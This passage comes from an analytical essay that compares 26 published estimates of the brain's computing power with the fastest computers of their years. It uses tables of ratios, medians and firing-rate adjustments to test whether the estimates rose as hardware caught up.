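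Eight of the nine estimates assume a firing rate of at least 7.5 Hz, and several assume 100 Hz or more. Only the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 estimate uses 1 Hz, the top of the range that Carlsmith considers realistic. Because nearly all the rates are too high, averaging the estimates would not remove the error.

Estimates can also match even when they rest on different assumptions about the brain. Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 Hz, and in 2005 Dix multiplied 10^14 synapses by 100 Hz. Both got 10^16, although their figures for each input differed by a factor of ten.

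AI Impacts' communication estimate uses a different method but still depends on the same synapse count. It measures traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer follows links in a large network. AI Impacts put the brain at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS by treating each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversed link. Eight supercomputers had roughly 500 FLOP/s per TEPS, a ratio that gives about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The result is a synapse-count estimate multiplied by 500, and any error in the firing rate carries over.

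Estimates based on working programs avoid this problem because they don't need a firing rate. In 2019 Drexler compared programs for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. This supports Carlsmith's central value better than another synapse count would. But it is not fully independent of Carlsmith's own check with image programs. That check grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Drexler's work had inspired some of Amodei's analysis.

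## Whether the estimates rose as computers caught up

Someone reading the estimates in date order may suspect that estimators always set the brain's computing power just above that of the best computer at the time. If so, computers would always seem a few years from matching the brain, however fast they became, and forecasts based on the estimates would mean little.

Press coverage encourages the suspicion that the estimates rose as computers caught up. ScienceAlert's *your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers* reports a comparison by AI Impacts, which put the brain at between one and 30 times the speed of IBM's Sequoia at moving data. Elhefnawy (2022), in *How Powerful Would a Genuinely Thinking Computer Have to Be?*, points out that the K computer reached Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, and that popular science articles now commonly put the brain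 at 10^18. Elhefnawy doesn't accuse anyone of adjusting the figures, but the new popular figure was again slightly out of reach, since the fastest computer when the essay appeared was Fugaku, at 4.4×10^17.

### Twenty-six estimates and the computers of their day

The table below covers estimates of the computation the brain performs or the computing power needed to match it. It leaves out simulations, which measure something different, and ceilings based on Landauer's principle. It also leaves out two synapse counts that are hard to date. Seitz's is undated, and the 2008 roadmap dates Malickas's to 1996, while Carlsmith dates it to 2007.

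Where an author gave a range, the table uses its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Moravec's 1976 entry is a million PDP-10s at a million instructions per second each. Sarpeshkar's 1997 entry is the product of the inputs that Carlsmith quotes. Computer speeds are in FLOP/s, except the 1958 speed, which is in instructions per second.

| Year | Author | Method | Unit | Estimate per second | Fastest computer | Estimate ÷ computer |
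|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Von Neumann | Nerve cell inputs | Bits | 1.4×10^11 | 7.5×10^4 | 2 million |
| 1976 | Moravec | Functional | Instructions | 10^12 | 1.6×10^8 | 6,000 |
| 1988 | Moravec | Functional | Instructions | 10^13 | 2×10^9 | 5,000 |
| 1989 | Merkle | Synapse count | Synaptic operations | 10^16 | 2×10^9 | 5 million |
| 1989 | Merkle | Energy use | Synaptic operations | 2×10^15 | 2×10^9 | 900,000 |
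| 1989 | Merkle | Functional | Additions | 10^13 | 2×10^9 | 5,000 |
| 1990 | Mead | Synapse count | Complex operations | 10^16 | 4×10^9 | 2.5 million |
| 1996 | Freitas | Synapse count | Bits | 10^14 | 4×10^11 | 300 |
| 1997 | Sarpeshkar | Synapse count | Synaptic operations | 2×10^15 | 10^12 | 2,000 |
| 1998 | Moravec | Functional | Instructions | 10^14 | 10^12 | 90 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Synapse count | Operations | 10^17 | 10^12 | 90,000 |
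| 1998 | Sandberg | Synapse count | Instructions | 10^16 | 10^12 | 9,000 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Synapse count | Calculations | 2×10^16 | 2×10^12 | 10,000 |
| 2002 | Thagard | Proteins | Calculations | 10^23 | 4×10^13 | 3 billion |
| 2004 | University of Manchester | Synapse count | Connections | 10^16 | 7×10^13 | 140 |
| 2005 | Dix | Synapse count | Synaptic operations | 10^16 | 3×10^14 | 36 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Functional | Calculations | 10^16 | 3×10^14 | 36 |
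| 2006 | Tuszynski | Microtubules | FLOPs | 10^28 | 3×10^14 | 4×10^13 |
| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | Synapse count | FLOPs | 6×10^16 | 2.6×10^15 | 23 |
| 2012 | Martins and colleagues | Synapse count | Spikes at synapses | 4×10^15 | 1.8×10^16 | 0.2 |
| 2012 | Kurzweil | Functional | Calculations | 10^14 | 1.8×10^16 | 0.006 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | Dendrites | FLOPs | 10^21 | 3.4×10^16 | 30,000 |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | Communication | FLOPs | 6×10^16 | 3.4×10^16 | 1.6 |
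| 2017 | Tegmark | Synapse count | FLOPs | 10^15 | 9×10^16 | 0.01 |
| 2019 | Drexler | Functional | FLOPs | 10^15 | 1.5×10^17 | 0.007 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | Synapse count | FLOPs | 10^15 | 4.4×10^17 | 0.002 |

The ratio of brain estimates to the speed of the fastest computer of the same year fell from thousands or millions around 1990 to well below one. It would have stayed a little above one if estimators had been keeping the brain just ahead of computers. All 19 estimates up to 2010 exceed the speed of the fastest computer of their year, while five of the seven since then fall below it. The units differ, so the individual ratios are rough, but no plausible conversion would eliminate a fall this large.

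The medians by period show the same fall:

| Period | Number | Median estimate | Median without proteins, microtubules and dendrites | Median synapse count | Median ratio to fastest computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1990 | 7 | 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^16 | 900,000 |
| 1996–1999 | 6 | 4×10^15 | 4×10^15 | 10^16 | 4,000 |
| 2002–2010 | 6 | 2×10^16 | 10^16 | 10^16 | 70 |
| 2012–2020 | 7 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 0.01 |

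The median estimate rose about a thousandfold between the first period and the third, then fell. The early rise came mostly from a change in methods. Five of the first seven estimates, including the four lowest, aren't based on synapse counts.

The three estimates that include processes inside the neuron, by Thagard, Tuszynski and Dettmers, barely affect the medians but greatly raise the later average. The average exponent is 14.5 for the 13 estimates before 2000 and 17.6 for the 13 after, roughly a thousandfold rise. Without those three, the later average is 15.6 and the rise is about twelvefold. It shrinks to about threefold if the comparison also starts in 1988, which removes von Neumann's input rate and Moravec's first estimate. Averaging all the estimates therefore shows a large rise, but most of it comes from three people who thought the earlier estimates had counted the wrong parts.

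### Estimates that used the same method

Comparing synapse counts with one another avoids the change in methods. They went from 10^16 in 1989 to 10^17 in 1998, and were at 10^15 in 2017 and 2020. Much of this movement comes from the assumed firing rate. Dividing each published figure by its firing rate shows what its author would have got at 1 Hz:

| Estimate | Assumed rate | As published | At 1 Hz |
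|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10 Hz | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 100 Hz | 10^17 | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 200 Hz | 2×10^16 | 10^14 |
| Dix, 2005 | 100 Hz | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 5 Hz | 6×10^16 | 10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 1 Hz | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The estimates show no steady trend when calculated at a common rate. Sarpeshkar's figure stands out because he allowed at least 50 FLOPs per spike, while most of the others allowed one operation.

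Better evidence on firing rates explains part of the recent fall, but authors were slow to use it. Lennie published his energy calculation in 2003, but the estimates from 2004 and 2005 still assumed tens of hertz or more. The assumed rates also didn't simply fall as measurements improved, since Merkle and Mead used 10 Hz before Bostrom used 100 Hz and Kurzweil used 200 Hz.

Functional estimates give more support to the claim that estimates rose as computers caught up. They rose from 10^12 in 1976 to 10^14 in 1998 and 10^15 in 2019. The exception is Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, which was rounded up to 10^16.

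A functional estimate could rise with hardware even if nobody intended it to, because it starts from a program that already works, and researchers write programs to suit the computers they have. The neural networks that Carlsmith considered for the retina needed at least 10,000 times as much computing as Moravec's vision programs, and nobody could have run them in 1988. The networks also reproduce more of what the retina does, so some of the increase is a correction, but the rest may be inefficiency that cheap computing allowed.

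### Moravec and Kurzweil

Comparing one person's estimates over time is a useful check, because the person stays the same while computers improve. Whether Moravec's estimates rose depends on which of his 1976 calculations is used. The millionfold gap he gave between computers and the brain implies 10^12 instructions per second, so his estimate rose a hundredfold by 1998. Without his arbitrary cut to the vision figure, the 1976 estimate becomes 1.6×10^13, followed by 10^13 and then 10^14 in 1998. His other 1976 calculation, in bits per second, gave 4×10^13, which would make the series nearly level.

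None of these versions keeps pace with the growth in computer speed. The fastest computer in 1998 was over 6,000 times faster than the fastest in 1976. The last rise, from 10^13 to 10^14, came entirely from his changing the scaling factor.

Kurzweil's estimates fell instead, from 2×10^16 in 1999 to 10^16 in 2005 and 10^14 in 2012, and he kept that last figure in 2024. The fastest computer became nearly a million times faster between 1999 and 2024. The K computer had already passed his 2005 estimate when he lowered it to 10^14.

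### When computers passed each figure

The drift claim also predicts that estimates will rise after a computer overtakes them. The next table compares the median estimate before and after each milestone, without the three estimates that look inside the neuron and without any from the milestone year itself:

| Speed, FLOP/s | First computer to pass it | Year | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
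|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L | 2005 | 2×10^15 | 10^15 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | 2008 | 4×10^15 | 10^15 |
| 10^16 | K computer | 2011 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| 10^18 | Frontier | 2022 | 2×10^15 | 10^14 |

The median estimate was lower after every milestone, so no row shows the predicted rise. The four comparisons are not independent, because the same few recent estimates appear in the first three rows. The last row has only two later figures, from Byrnes in 2023 and Kurzweil in 2024. Bostrom also left his upper bound at 10^17 in the four postscripts he added to his paper between 1998 and 2008, even though one reported that Blue Gene/L had passed his lower bound.

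The dates depend on the benchmark, and these use the one behind the main supercomputer ranking, which measures speed at dense arithmetic. According to TOP500 (2026), which publishes the ranking, LineShine still led in November 2026 with 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s. It also came first on a second benchmark, which depends more on fetching data from memory, with 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s. By that measure, the fastest computer has passed 10^16 but is still far below 10^18.

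The ranking can also understate the computing power available for AI work. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that LineShine came only fourth on a benchmark closer to AI. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* warns that custom hardware can be much faster than a general-purpose machine at one kind of calculation, so forecasts based on ordinary computers may give dates that are too late. If the comparison used AI clusters such as xAI's Colossus, the recent ratios of brain estimate to computer speed would be even smaller.

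Even if the estimates had risen after a milestone, that wouldn't have proved bad faith. If a computer with the brain's supposed speed can't do what a person does, the estimate may have been too low. Elhefnawy gives another reason, which is that AI researchers have rarely had access to supercomputers. The machines are so expensive to build and run that their owners have mostly used them for work such as climate simulation and code-breaking. K's arrival in 2011 therefore did little to test Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16, since hardly anyone tried to run anything like a mind on the machine.

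### Where the figure of 10^18 came from

The main table leaves out estimates for simulating a brain, and including them makes the claim that estimates drifted upward look stronger. Leitl's 10^20 of 1997 is the only one before 2000. Later ones include Kurzweil's 10^19 for copying a particular person, the roadmap's 10^18 for a spiking network, Modha's 10^18, and Markram's 10^18 and 4×10^29. With all six added, the median rises about 30-fold, from 2×10^15 before 2000 to 6×10^16 after, compared with fivefold without them. Most of the 30-fold increase comes from more people estimating what it would take to simulate a brain rather than match one.

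The popular figure of an exaflop probably comes from this group. Three of its members gave 10^18 between 2008 and 2012, when the industry was planning exascale computers. The suspicion therefore fits this group best, because a target for the next generation of supercomputers became known as the speed of the brain. But even this figure didn't keep rising. Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 10^19 only matches the roadmap's corrected figure.

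### Authors and motives

The people making estimates also changed. In the 1980s and 1990s, many were interested in nanotechnology or in copying minds. Thagard and Dettmers, who gave two of the three highest figures, were disputing Kurzweil's forecasts. The three latest estimates in the table, all 10^15, came from Tegmark, Drexler and Carlsmith, who were writing about the prospects of advanced AI. They may agree partly because they move in the same circles, and Carlsmith's choice of experts may have favoured low figures. The recent fall could therefore come from a change in who publishes estimates as well as from better evidence.

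It is hard to test whether motives influenced the estimates. In the 1970s, Moravec described a motive that would push them down. He thought AI researchers had stopped discussing how inadequate their computers were, partly because admitting it might make the field look impractical and cost it funding. Supercomputer makers have the opposite incentive, because an estimate slightly beyond today's machines gives customers a reason to buy the next one. Kurzweil's lower figure brought forward the date at which $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a brain's, but the arithmetic of his neocortex theory leads to 10^14 regardless of what he hoped to find.

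The suspected motive for raising the estimates, a wish to keep the brain out of computers' reach, fits few of these authors. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all published dates by which they expected computers to overtake the brain. So did AI Impacts, in the work behind ScienceAlert's headline. It estimated that renting hardware to match the brain's data traffic cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and that hardware costing $100 an hour could match the brain in seven to 14 years.

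### What a sample this small can show

The 26 estimates come from only 19 authors or groups, and four people made 11 of them. Many of the authors had read one another's work. The 13 synapse counts are the most comparable, so they are the best estimates for measuring how much drift could go undetected in the data.

The average exponent is 15.8 for the seven synapse counts up to 1999 and 15.7 for the six from 2004 on. The sample is small and the counts scatter widely, so a modest drift in either direction can't be ruled out. The 95 percent range for the change runs from roughly a tenfold fall to a ninefold rise if the counts are treated as independent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the authors influenced one another. But the computers in the later group were on average about 30,000 times faster than those in the earlier one, and the synapse counts would have had to rise by about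 that much to keep the brain equally far ahead.
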